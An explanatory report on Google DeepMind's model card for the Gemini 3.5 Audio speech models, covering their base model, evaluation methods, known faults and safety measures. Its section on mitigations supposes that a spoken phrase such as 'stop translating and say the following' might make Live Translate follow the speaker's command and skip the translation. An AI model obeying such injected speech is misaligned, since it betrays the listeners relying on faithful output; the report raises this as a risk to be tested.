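# Google DeepMind's Model Card for Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate and Transcribe)

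## The speech models, the dates of the card and the base model

Gemini 3.5 Audio is the name Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives to three speech models in its Gemini family. Live Translate turns speech in one language into speech in another while the speaker is still talking. Transcribe and Transcribe Live turn speech into text.

A model card is a short document in which a developer states what a model is, what it is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews of how an advanced AI model was designed and evaluated". Google DeepMind has published two versions of the card for Gemini 3.5 Audio. The June version, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), is a four-page PDF that covers only translation. The August version, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe,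 Transcribe Live)* (2026), is a web page that adds the two transcription models.

### Continuous translation and the launch of June 2026

Live Translate produces translated speech while the speaker is still talking, whereas most speech translation software waits for the speaker to stop before processing the utterance and playing a translation. Google's launch post, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, says that the translation stays a few seconds behind the speaker throughout a session and that the translated voice keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch.

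Google acknowledges in the same post that the design involves a trade-off. Translating at once keeps the model in step with the speaker, but waiting gives it more context and can improve the translation. For example, a German speaker may hold back the main verb until the end of a long clause. An English sentence needs that verb near the start, so a system that speaks early has to predict it and cannot change audio that has already played.

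According to Google's developer guide, a developer starts by opening a session on the Gemini Live API, which lets outside software exchange audio with Gemini models in real time. The developer sets a code for the target language, which defaults to English, and the developer's program sends raw audio in 100-millisecond chunks. The model detects the source language and returns a spoken translation, plus text transcripts of the original and the translation if the developer requests them. If the speaker is already using the target language, the model stays silent unless the developer has turned on a setting that makes it repeat the words.

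The guide contrasts this with the conversational models on the same interface, which act as assistants. They rely on pauses to time their answers, accept instructions and can call tools such as Google Search. Live Translate acts as an interpreter and accepts neither tools nor instructions.

Google advertises more than 70 languages. The list in the developer guide has 78 entries, including two for Chinese (simplified and traditional) and two for Portuguese (Brazil and Portugal). Counting each pair as one language gives 76. Neither version of the model card gives a number or a list.

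Google launched Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on 9 June 2026. PPC Land (2026), a news site on online marketing, gives that date for the launch post and names its writers, the product manager Anuda Weerasinghe and the engineer Tony Lu. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Live Translate With Real-Time Speech Translation* (2026) reproduces posts from two Google accounts with the same date. Google released the model that day to everyone in the Google Translate app on Android and iOS, and to developers as a public preview in the Live API and in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models.

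Google planned a slower release in Google Meet, its video-meeting service, with a private preview for selected business customers in June and a wider rollout later in the year. Speech translation in Meet had until then handled five languages, and only to and from English. The new model was to raise that to more than 70 languages and over 2,000 combinations within one meeting. The June version of the card lists Google Translate, AI Studio and the Gemini API as distribution channels but not Meet, perhaps because so few customers had access. Google DeepMind's later product page, *Live dialogue*, lists the model as generally available, so the preview stage has since ended.

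In December 2025 Google released a forerunner of Live Translate, a test version of live translation through headphones in the Translate app, at first on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India. Xu and Sainath announced it in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, alongside an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, a speech model of the previous generation. They already claimed that it covered over 70 languages and 2,000 language pairs and preserved intonation, pacing and pitch, so these claims were not new in June.

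The beta had two modes. In the first, a listener wore headphones and heard the surrounding speech in one chosen language. The second was for a conversation between two people. In Xu and Sainath's example, the phone played the Hindi translation once the English speaker had finished, so the speaker and the translation still took turns, at least in one direction. They also said that the feature would reach the Gemini API in 2026, and Live Translate did.

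### Three dates for one card

The June version gives its date only as "Published: June 2026", without a day. The launch post, dated 9 June, refers readers to the model card for Google's approach to safety, which suggests that the card was up, or about to go up, when the post appeared. No older copy of DeepMind's index with a June entry for Live Translate has turned up, so dating the card to 9 June remains an inference.

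The card's web page has "Published 26 August 2026" at the top, but the index lists the same card as "Updated 26 August 2026". Someone who saw only the page could conclude that the card, or even the model, was new that day.

The June PDF proves that an earlier version of the card existed. The word "Updated" in the index does not prove this by itself, because Google DeepMind puts it before every date in the list, under a column headed "Published or updated date". Gemini 3 Pro is listed as "Updated 18 November 2025", in the month of its release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "Updated 19 February 2026", in the month of its first card.

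The same index has a close parallel for an earlier speech model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the card for that model, is dated 26 March 2026. The index has no entry for that date, but it has a combined entry, "Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio (Flash Live, TTS)", dated 15 April, where TTS stands for text-to-speech. The company seems to keep one entry for each group of audio models and replace the date when another model joins the group. The launch of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which Android Authority reported, probably prompted the change for Gemini 3.5 Audio.

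The August version has no change log and doesn't mention the June version. Google DeepMind warns in both that it may update its cards, but anyone who wants to know what changed has to compare the two texts. At least one difference is puzzling. The June version lists audio as the only input to Live Translate, whereas the August version lists "Audio and text". The developer guide rules out text input for translation, and the model's page for developers, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, also lists speech as the only input. Google may have added text input over the summer, or it may have carried the phrase over from the transcription models, and a one-line change log would have made clear which.

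### Gemini 3 Pro as the base model

According to both versions of the card, Google DeepMind developed the speech models from Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship of November 2025. The product name could easily lead a reader to mistake Live Translate for an offshoot of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model released three weeks earlier, and some posts at launch called it "3.5 Flash Live Translate".

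The products numbered 3.5 have three different immediate bases. Gemini 3.5 Audio is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash as that model's base, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The word "Flash" does not reliably indicate the base either, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the March speech model, is also based on Gemini 3 Pro.

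| Model | Date of card | Base model named in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and Transcribe Live | August 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro |

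Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The speech models share that base and were not built on 3.1 Pro, even though it came out between Gemini 3 Pro and Live Translate. This matters because Google DeepMind relies partly on tests of 3.1 Pro for its conclusion about severe risks.

### What the Gemini 3 Pro card supplies

Google DeepMind names the base model and leaves most of the technical description to that model's card. The June version of the audio card refers readers there under eight headings, including architecture, training data, data processing, hardware and software, and the August version does so under ten.

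Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts model built on the transformer, the standard design for language models. Such a model processes its input as tokens, small units of text, image or sound. The network contains many groups of parameters, called "experts", and learns to use only a few of them for each token. The model's total capacity can therefore grow without a matching rise in the computation per token. Google DeepMind gives neither the number of experts nor the number of parameters. It states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so the chain of base models ends with it.

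Pre-training teaches a model general patterns from a very large amount of data. For pre-training, Google DeepMind used web documents, text, code, images, video and audio, "including speech and other audio types". Post-training then shapes how the model responds. For this stage, the company used examples of instructions, human preference judgements and data for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs.

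The training data came from public datasets, web crawling, commercial licences, users of Google products, Google's business and staff, and other AI models. Google DeepMind removed duplicates, followed the robots.txt files that websites use to block crawlers, and filtered the data for safety and quality. It trained the model on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units, using the software JAX and ML Pathways.

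Gemini 3 Pro, the base model for the speech models, accepts audio but outputs only text. Its card can explain how Live Translate might come to understand speech, but it contains nothing on how any Gemini model produces a voice.

A second public document, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), covers the training data of "the Gemini 3 Pro family of models" and was last updated on 2 July 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish such a summary on an official template, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

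It adds little on audio. The template offers only three bands for the amount (under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, over 1 million hours), so the answer is at best a rough scale for the whole model family. Google describes the content as recorded and digitized sound, including speech recordings and sound effects. It says the range of languages is broad, includes the official languages of the EU and is "representative of the internet in general". There is no breakdown of speech by language, which would help most in judging a translator that Google says can handle both English and Kinyarwanda.

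Google also does not name the 3.5 speech models in the summary. Its examples of family members include Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not Live Translate, which had been public for more than three weeks by the date of the update. The summary probably still covers Live Translate, because Google introduces the names with "such as" and states that each subsequent model in the family builds on Gemini 3 Pro, a description that fits Live Translate.

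In December 2025, the advocacy group Open Future had already complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the training-data passage in the Gemini 3 card was much less detailed than the EU template requires. The summary partly answers that complaint because it follows the template. But the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collected and graded 80 such summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports widespread vagueness. In its *Gemma 4* evaluation, the lab took points off Google's summary for that model mainly because it stays general where the template requires detail. The lab also noted that the text differs only minimally from the summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

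All of this concerns the base model. Neither version of the card describes the further training that turned it into a speech translator. Google DeepMind does not disclose which recordings of translated speech it used, how many hours there were or in which languages, or whose voices the model learned from. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists user data among the model's data sources, but neither version of the Gemini 3.5 Audio card states whether conversations in the Google Translate app were used to train Live Translate. Google DeepMind also does not explain how the model learned when to speak and when to wait, the skill that sets it apart from systems that work in turns.

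The card does not define "based on". Google DeepMind could have trained Gemini 3 Pro itself further on speech, or it could have first trained a smaller network to imitate Gemini 3 Pro, a common technique known as distillation. In the August version, Google DeepMind calls the audio models "cost-efficient and fast", which would fit a smaller network but does not prove that the company used one. If it did use distillation, the architecture description in the Gemini 3 Pro card might apply only in part to Live Translate.

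## The June 2026 version: intended use, quality tests and known limits of Live Translate

The June version of the card describes Live Translate's intended use in two sentences. According to the card, the model "enables low-latency, real-time translation interactions" and turns a continuous stream of audio into immediate, human-like speech. The card gives no examples of suitable or unsuitable settings, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for acceptable use. In the launch post, Google suggests using the model for calls, meetings, lessons and broadcasts. Google also reports that the ride-hailing company Grab, whose users make over 10 million voice calls a month through the company, is testing the model for communication between drivers and travellers at pickups.

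The model accepts up to 128K tokens of audio and can output up to 64K tokens of audio and text. Google's developer page lists the exact limits as 131,072 and 65,536. The card doesn't convert either limit into minutes. On Google's developer forum, one user asked whether the model could run through a four-hour meeting. A developer who uses it to translate Spanish church services of 60 to 90 minutes into English reported test results in a forum post, *Field report* (2026). Settings for resuming an interrupted session and compressing its context made the connection fail on 20 June but worked on 2 July. The developer asked whether Google now officially supported these settings or might withdraw them again.

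The June version names Google Translate, Google AI Studio and the Gemini API as distribution channels, but not Google Meet. Google's cloud documentation lists one more channel, a preview on Agent Platform (Google's service for businesses) with a release date of August 2026.

### Translation quality and AutoMQM

Google DeepMind tested the model's translation quality, its delay and how natural its voice sounds. It measured translation quality with AutoMQM, a method that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023).

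The method is modeled on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a procedure for human experts. An expert who gives a translation a single mark tends to judge hastily, and the mark doesn't show what went wrong. Under MQM, the expert instead highlights each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error (such as a mistranslation, an omission, bad grammar or awkward style) and labels it major or minor. A fixed formula converts these labels into a score.

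AutoMQM gives the expert's job to a large language model. The model receives the source sentence, the translation and, in some set-ups, a correct translation by a human. The prompt tells it to treat real translation or grammar mistakes as major and small imperfections or matters of taste as minor. It also contains a few translations with the errors already marked, because without such examples the models gave answers that were uninformative or hard to parse. The model returns a list of errors, and the formula adds up their weights:

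| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Text too garbled or unrelated to count as a translation | 25 |

A perfect sentence scores 0 and the worst possible sentence scores 25. Suppose the system translates an invented German announcement, "Der Zug nach Bern fährt heute erst um zehn Uhr ab" (today's train to Bern doesn't leave until ten), as "The train to Basel departs today only at ten o'clock." The evaluator should mark "Basel" as a major mistranslation, for 5 points, and "today only at ten o'clock" as a minor style error, for 1 point, giving the sentence a score of 6. If the system had translated "Bern" correctly, the score would be 1. Five minor style errors would add as many points as the wrong city, although only the wrong city would put a traveller on the wrong train.

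Fernandes and colleagues tested AutoMQM with PaLM-2, a Google language model from 2023, by checking how often it ranked two translation systems in the same order as human experts did. The larger version of PaLM-2, given a human translation for reference, agreed with the experts on 87.6% of the pairs, compared with 81.1% for the strongest conventional metric tested, which was trained on human ratings. The conventional metric did better on single sentences. For English to German, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.43 for AutoMQM. The language models found over half of the words in major errors, but they marked about five words per error, while the experts marked about two. AutoMQM looks better suited to comparing two versions of a translator over many sentences than to judging any one sentence.

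These results are for written text translated from English to German and from Chinese to English. Fernandes and colleagues could not run AutoMQM on Kazakh or Gujarati because nobody had marked errors in those languages for use as examples. When prompted only for a score, the language models did worse on these two languages than the best conventional metric. Live Translate covers both, along with dozens of other languages for which the 2023 paper offers no evidence. A stronger evaluator may have closed the gap since, but Google DeepMind doesn't name the language model it used, and it describes the test material only as "a variety of language pairs and content types".

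The card also doesn't specify the scoring. *MQM-APE* (2024), a later paper on evaluators of this kind, uses three levels of severity (critical, major and minor), so the name AutoMQM alone doesn't determine the scale.

The card also doesn't specify how Google obtained the text for scoring. AutoMQM scores text, but Live Translate produces speech. Google could have used the transcript that the model supplies with its translation, but this would miss any words garbled in the audio. Or it could have run the audio through a speech recogniser, as *DIAL-S2ST* (2026), a paper on controlling delay in live translation, did for its own tests, but then the recogniser's mistakes could count against the translator.

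### Two measures of delay

Google DeepMind measured delay in two ways. Initial latency is the time from the start of the original speech to the start of the translated speech, as identified by voice-detection software. Word-level latency is the average time from the end of each source word to the start of the translated word matched to it.

The two can differ widely. In the following example, which uses invented times, a speaker starts saying "Mañana cerramos la oficina temprano" ("Tomorrow we're closing the office early") at zero seconds. The table leaves out the article for simplicity.

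| Source word and its end | Translation | System A starts | Delay of A | System B starts | Delay of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mañana, 0.5 s | tomorrow | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.0 s |
| cerramos, 1.1 s | we're closing | 5.1 s | 4.0 s | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |
| oficina, 1.8 s | office | 5.8 s | 4.0 s | 3.8 s | 2.0 s |
| temprano, 2.4 s | early | 6.4 s | 4.0 s | 4.4 s | 2.0 s |

System A has a shorter initial latency than system B (1.0 second against 2.5) but a longer word-level latency. A's word-level latency is (0.5 + 4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0) ÷ 4, or about 3.1 seconds, and B's is 2.0 seconds. A plays its first word promptly, but the rest come late. A system could reduce its initial latency even further by opening every translation with "well", because the software detects a voice regardless of what it says.

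Words that the system skips presumably don't count toward the average word-level latency, because they have no counterparts to match. The figure therefore needs a quality score beside it, such as MQM, which counts omissions as errors. *DIAL-S2ST* also reports how late the translation finishes, which Google's two measures don't capture directly.

Measured delay may not fully determine how prompt an interpretation feels, either. *Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals* (2026) examined ratings by professional evaluators and found that interpretations with high marks for quality tended to get high marks for promptness too, even when different evaluators judged the two.

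### Naturalness of the voice

For naturalness, the card refers to "established speech synthesis quality metrics" and lists the faults they should catch. Choppy audio has gaps or jumps within a sentence. Voice drift is when the voice gradually changes into a different one during a session. Artifacts are sounds that don't belong in the speech, such as clicks or a metallic ring.

Google DeepMind doesn't name the metrics, but *DIAL-S2ST* is an example of what researchers use. It estimates naturalness with UTMOS, a program that predicts how human listeners would rate a recording. To check whether the translation keeps the speaker's voice, it converts the original and translated speech into lists of numbers that characterise each voice, and measures how similar the lists are. Comparing the first and tenth minutes of a session in the same way could detect drift in the voice. This requires long recordings,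 and the card doesn't give the length of Google's.

### No scores in the card and no independent tests

The June version reports no scores for translation quality, delay or naturalness, and names no competing system or earlier model for comparison. Google DeepMind says it ran its own "internal implementations" of the tests on output from the Gemini Live API. The closest thing to a figure for delay is the launch post's phrase "just a few seconds behind the speaker". The praise for quality in that post comes from companies Google chose to quote.

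In the August version, Google DeepMind drops the description of the three tests and refers readers to a separate document, "Evals & Methodology for 3.5 Live Translate". No copy has turned up, so it is unclear whether the document contains scores. The equivalent for an earlier speech model, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026), has "Results" in its heading and names benchmarks from outside the company's card, including Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 recordings with questions. But those benchmarks test conversation and reasoning about sound, and provide little information about translation.

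No 2026 scholarly study measuring Live Translate has turned up either, though researchers have tested its rivals. *PACT* (2026) compared speech translation systems that included Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but none from Google. Ding's *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) studied interpreting between English and Chinese but left out Google Meet, whose translation feature was still a beta for certain paying subscribers when she collected her data. She also cites a test by the World Health Organization's interpreters, who found another product, Wordly, well below acceptable quality in Chinese.

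"A few seconds" is a vague description, because the delay can differ by several seconds between target languages. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) tested a rival system, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, on English speech and measured a delay of 5.3 seconds into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. If Live Translate's delay varies as much, a single figure for more than 70 languages would be of little use to someone listening in Japanese.

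One direct comparison comes from Gradium, a competitor that sells speech models and has an interest in the result. Gradium claims that its own translator balances accuracy and delay better than Live Translate and an OpenAI model. It measured accuracy with BLEU, which counts overlapping words between a translation and a reference. Fernandes and colleagues warned in 2023 that BLEU has little correlation with human judgement when the systems are good.

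### Known limits in use

The card gives more information about faults than about scores. Its list of faults starts with the voice, which may shift after a long pause, change gender, or stay the same while several people speak in quick succession. (The August version no longer mentions gender.) Google's developer guide, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, adds that the model may pick the wrong gender based on how the speech starts. These voice faults are mostly a distraction in a lecture, but they can mislead in a negotiation, because a listener who hears two people in one voice may not notice that the second has contradicted the first.

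On several dates, the developer of the church translations heard the voice change character a few minutes into an uninterrupted session of about ten minutes. This looks like the drift that Google DeepMind says it tested for, and rapid changes of speaker are unlikely to have caused it because the recordings were sermons. The developer also tried to keep the voice constant by selecting a female one from Google's catalogue. The system accepted the setting but still translated the male preacher in a male voice. This is one user's account, based on listening, though the developer repeated the tests in early July.

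Language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages. Such accents will often come up, since people in international meetings commonly speak a second language. The guide gives Spanish and Portuguese as an example of similar languages. It adds, as the card does not, that a detection error should affect only the transcript of the original and that the translation should still be accurate, but Google cites no test for this. An error might still affect the translation, because the model stays silent by default when it detects the target language. If it misidentified Spanish as Portuguese while translating into Portuguese, it might leave the sentence out.

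The card is more cautious about noise than the launch post, in which Google told customers that the model's robustness lets applications cope with "loud, unpredictable environments". The card warns that the model may not ignore all background audio. The cloud documentation adds that strong background chatter or overlapping speakers can make the translation ambiguous, and both may well occur when a driver and a passenger talk at a busy kerb.

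The last limit concerns echoing, an optional setting that makes the model repeat speech already in the target language. Echoing is useful when listeners hear only the translated channel. At a bilingual panel with English as the target, they would otherwise hear silence whenever a panellist spoke English. Because the model generates the repeated speech as new audio, background noise or music can leave artifacts in it. Google advises developers to switch echoing off for one-way interpreting, where listeners can hear the original anyway. The setting's name is easy to misunderstand, and the user with the four-hour meeting, who wanted text only, turned echoing off and still heard the translated voice. The setting has no effect on speech in other languages.

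Apart from a general reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card, the list of known limits contains nothing on mistranslation itself. Google DeepMind doesn't warn about wrong numbers, garbled names or dropped clauses, or identify any language in which the model is weaker. A developer reported another fault on the developer forum, in a post titled *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview intermittently outputs English instead of configured target language*. The developer had set Spanish as the target and sometimes got English, the default.

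## The August 2026 version: transcription, content safety and mitigations

### Transcribe and Transcribe Live

Google released its two transcription models on 26 August 2026, the date of the card's new version. Transcribe works on finished recordings, such as meetings and call logs. Transcribe Live returns text while the person is still speaking, with a delay of under a second according to Google's launch post, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*.

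In the August version, Google DeepMind suggests using both models for "real-time context-aware transcription, agentic voice features, and low-latency conversational agents". In one example from the launch post, the model works in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, where it can use the screen contents and chat history, with the user's permission, to get a file name right. In another, a user of the Gemini app on macOS speaks a command, such as to summarise a file or make an image, and the model passes the task to another Gemini model. *AI transcription*, Google DeepMind's product page, also lists uses such as captions and lecture notes, and suggests labelling speakers to support compliance audits.

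The card limits input to 96K tokens of audio and text and output to 32K tokens of text. The limits that a developer will notice sooner are on a page for developers, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (2026):

| | Transcribe | Transcribe Live |
|---|---|---|
| Longest recording or session | 1 hour, or 30 minutes with speaker labels or timestamps | 10 minutes |
| Speaker labels | up to 8 speakers, experimental for 3 or more | none |
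| Timestamps for each word | yes, but they reduce accuracy | none |
| Custom vocabulary | up to 1,000 terms, best with up to 100 | up to 1,000 terms, best with up to 100 |

Anyone captioning a 90-minute lecture with Transcribe Live therefore needs at least nine sessions.

The card lists three faults in the transcription models: hallucinations, occasional slowness and timeouts. Google DeepMind took the wording almost unchanged from the Gemini 3 Pro card, where it describes a general-purpose model. In a transcript, a hallucination is a word or sentence that nobody spoke. It is punctuated like the rest of the text, so a reader without the recording is unlikely to spot it. The card doesn't include an estimate of how often hallucinations occur or under what conditions.

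The models also omit some words by design. A feature called smart transcription removes filler words and resolves self-corrections, so "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday" should come out as a meeting on Wednesday. This is convenient for dictating a message, but the removed words may matter in a record of a disputed phone call.

### Error rates for transcription

The card contains no error rates. It refers readers to a separate page, "Evals & Methodology for 3.5 Live Transcribe", but no copy of that page has been found. The launch post does give figures.

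The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the model's text divided by the number of words in a transcript checked by humans. Google cites rates of 2.6% for recordings and 4.0% for live audio, measured by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. At an assumed 150 words a minute, that would be about 39 and 60 errors in ten minutes of speech.

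Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes the test, which uses about eight hours of audio from three collections. Half the weight goes to 469 clips of the kind of speech that voice agents receive, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Speeches in the European Parliament and companies' earnings calls each get a quarter. The evaluators ignore differences in capitalization, punctuation and how numbers are written, and delete "uh" and "um" before comparing. The recordings all appear to be in English.

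Artificial Analysis asks for a verbatim transcript from any model that accepts a prompt, and its scoring would penalize smart transcription. If a speaker says "Send it to Anna, no, to Maria" and the model writes "Send it to Maria", the user may prefer this, but three of the seven words are missing, which is an error rate of 43%. The published 2.6% probably measures plain transcription, not the polished text that Google advertises.

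The measure is also a poor indicator of hallucination, because one invented 12-word sentence in an hour-long recording of 9,000 words would raise the error rate by only 0.13 percentage points.

For other languages, Google reports 5.04% for recordings and 5.50% for live audio on FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark of read sentences. The average covers "a set of top languages and locales", which Google doesn't list. The models accept more than 85 languages, and those left out of the average presumably have less training data.

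The live figure puts Google close to the best of its competitors. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 3.6% for ElevenLabs' live model, 3.7% for Cartesia's and 5.1% for OpenAI's. The gain over the base model looks small. According to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.9% on an earlier edition of the same test without special training for transcription. Artificial Analysis has since twice expanded the set of spellings it accepts as equivalent, which tends to lower every model's error rate, so even the 0.3-point difference may overstate the progress.

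*Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, published by the dictation app maker Superwhisper, reports a higher average error rate of 8.2% over eight collections of recordings, including 10.7% on a set of meetings known as AMI. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the reference transcripts, since Artificial Analysis dropped its own AMI recordings in February because the transcripts were poor. Still, the two averages differ threefold, so developers have reason to test the model on their own audio.

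### Changes from the June version

Besides adding the transcription models, Google DeepMind changed the text on Live Translate. A comparison of the June version with the August version turns up these differences:

| Subject | June version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Input to Live Translate | audio | audio and text |
| Translated speech | "immediate, human-like spoken responses" | "immediate, spoken responses" |
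| Faults in the voice | may shift, change gender or get stuck | may shift or get stuck |
| Quality tests | described in the card | on a separate page |
| Knowledge cutoff | not stated | January 2025 |
| Red teaming | not mentioned | mentioned, without results |
| Safety policies | no separate heading | reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card |

Google DeepMind also rewrote the passage on severe risks. The card gives no reasons for any of these changes. Google may have removed the warning about gender because it had fixed the fault or just to shorten the sentence, and developers who rely on the card can't tell which.

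The August version adds a mention of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The sentence matches one in the Gemini 3 Pro card word for word, so it may not reflect an improvement in testing. The lists of reviews that follow it differ between the two cards. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists automated red teaming and red teaming by specialists from outside the development team who were "deliberately trying to spot weaknesses". For the audio models, the corresponding entry is "Human Evaluations" by specialist teams, with no mention of automated red teaming or the testers' independence. Google DeepMind may have used automated red teaming and independent testers but summarised the work loosely, or it may have tested the audio models less thoroughly than their base model.

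### Content safety and the Gemini 3 Pro card

Both versions list automated and human tests during and after training, and an ethics and safety review before release, but neither gives results for any of them. Both refer the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card for acceptable use, risks and mitigations.

The model card refers readers to Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy for the rules on acceptable use. Nobody may build the model into systems that engage in dangerous, illegal, sexually explicit, violent or hateful activities, compromise security, or mislead people. These rules concern bad intentions and offer no guidance to a hospital that wants to use Live Translate in good faith for a conversation about surgery.

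The same card lists six kinds of content that Gemini models should not generate: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. These policies are harder to apply to Live Translate and Transcribe than to a chatbot, because they pass on what somebody else has said. If a man threatens his neighbour in Polish, the neighbour needs an accurate translation of the threat. If a patient tells a doctor about a useless home remedy, the doctor needs to hear about it. A model that softened or omitted such statements to comply with the policies would produce an inaccurate translation or transcript.

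Faithful translation also has a drawback, because the model will repeat hate speech in dozens of languages in a natural voice. Google DeepMind doesn't disclose in either version of the model card whether Live Translate translates such speech, tones it down or produces no output.

The results in the Gemini 3 Pro card don't settle the matter. Google DeepMind compared the model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in automated safety tests. The score fell by 10.4 percentage points for text but rose by 0.2 for prompts in several languages and by 3.1 for images. Lower scores seem to be better, since the people who reviewed the losses for the company judged them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not egregious. Human red teamers found no egregious concerns, and the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety. None of the automated tests listed used audio.

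### Which mitigations carry over

The Gemini 3 Pro model card describes each mitigation in a few words. How much these mitigations protect a speech translator depends on the stage at which Google DeepMind applied them.

Of the mitigations, filtering the training data is the most likely to carry over. If Gemini 3 Pro was not trained on certain material, a model built from it starts without that material, although new speech data could bring some back. The same goes for conditional pre-training, which usually means tagging training text by qualities such as toxicity so that developers can later steer the model away from producing undesirable text.

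Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback came next (the critic is presumably another model). These stages teach a chatbot how to respond, including when to refuse. A translator doesn't answer requests, so much of that training has no obvious use in it, and the later training that turned the model into a translator may have weakened the effect of the rest.

Safety filtering in the product is the hardest mitigation to transfer from chatbots to live translation. A chatbot's filter can check a paragraph before the user sees it. Live Translate plays its output within seconds, and a filter that waited for the end of each sentence would add the delay that the model is designed to avoid. Google could run a filter on the transcript and cut off the sound when it finds harmful content, but by then the listener would have heard part of the sentence.

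One of the two main risks Google DeepMind names for Gemini 3 Pro is jailbreaking, in which a user gets the model to break its safety rules. Live Translate takes no written instructions, so a user could only try this through speech. Because the model is derived from one that follows instructions, it might conceivably obey a spoken "stop translating and say the following" instead of translating it. A jailbreak could do more harm with Transcribe in the macOS app, where the model can pass tasks to other models.

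The other risk is that the model's behaviour deteriorates over a long conversation. An interpreting session has no turns, but it can last an hour or more. The developer in the *Field report* who translates church services heard the voice change within minutes. Neither version of the audio card reports a test of either risk.

### The SynthID watermark

According to the launch post, Google marks all audio from its models with SynthID, a watermark that people can't hear but software can detect. The watermark is meant to keep AI-generated audio recognisable and so help prevent misinformation. This is the most concrete safeguard for Live Translate, but it is in neither version of the card, although Google refers readers to the card for safety information in that post.

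The watermark can help someone who already has a suspicious recording and access to a detector. If the detector finds the mark, Google's software very probably generated the voice. The watermark doesn't help a person on a live call, because it is inaudible by design.

Finding the watermark doesn't show whether a recording is deceptive, either. If a journalist finds it in a clip of a Brazilian minister speaking English, the minister may have said exactly that in Portuguese and had it translated live, or someone may have fabricated the speech with another Google model. The watermark should also be there when Live Translate repeats speech already in the target language, even though the words are then the speaker's own.

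If the watermark is missing, the voice may be human, it may come from another company's model, or the watermark may have been lost. The launch post gives no detection rates and no evidence on how well the watermark survives a telephone line, heavy compression or re-recording through a loudspeaker. Google's statement covers only audio, so it does not cover the text transcripts that accompany a translation or anything that Transcribe produces.

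### Voice imitation and harmful mistranslation

Google calls one feature of Live Translate "voice replication" in its developer guide. The card does not use the term, and it reports no tests of how closely the translated voice resembles the speaker's or of how people could use that resemblance.

Live Translate's design limits misuse because it only translates speech. A forger can't type a confession and have the model read it out in a colleague's voice. They would need a recording of the colleague, or a convincing imitator, saying the words in another language. The disputed listing of "text" as an input in the August version therefore also matters for safety. If the model could speak typed words in a copied voice, it would be much more useful for fraud.

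The guide describes no step to check whether the audio comes from a microphone or an old recording, or whether the speaker has agreed to have their voice reproduced in another language. The model can also imitate a speaker without anyone intending it when it gets stuck on one voice.

Mistranslations can cause harm even when nobody intends it. If a nurse says "fifteen milligrams" and the patient hears "fifty", the patient may take more than three times the intended dose. Such an error might barely change the average quality score discussed earlier, and the guide doesn't mention a confidence score that might warn the listener. A useful test would count errors in numbers, negations, names and medicines separately for each language. Transcribe needs a similar test for invented sentences. Google cites positive feedback on Transcribe from Intellitek Health, so its use in medicine is plausible.

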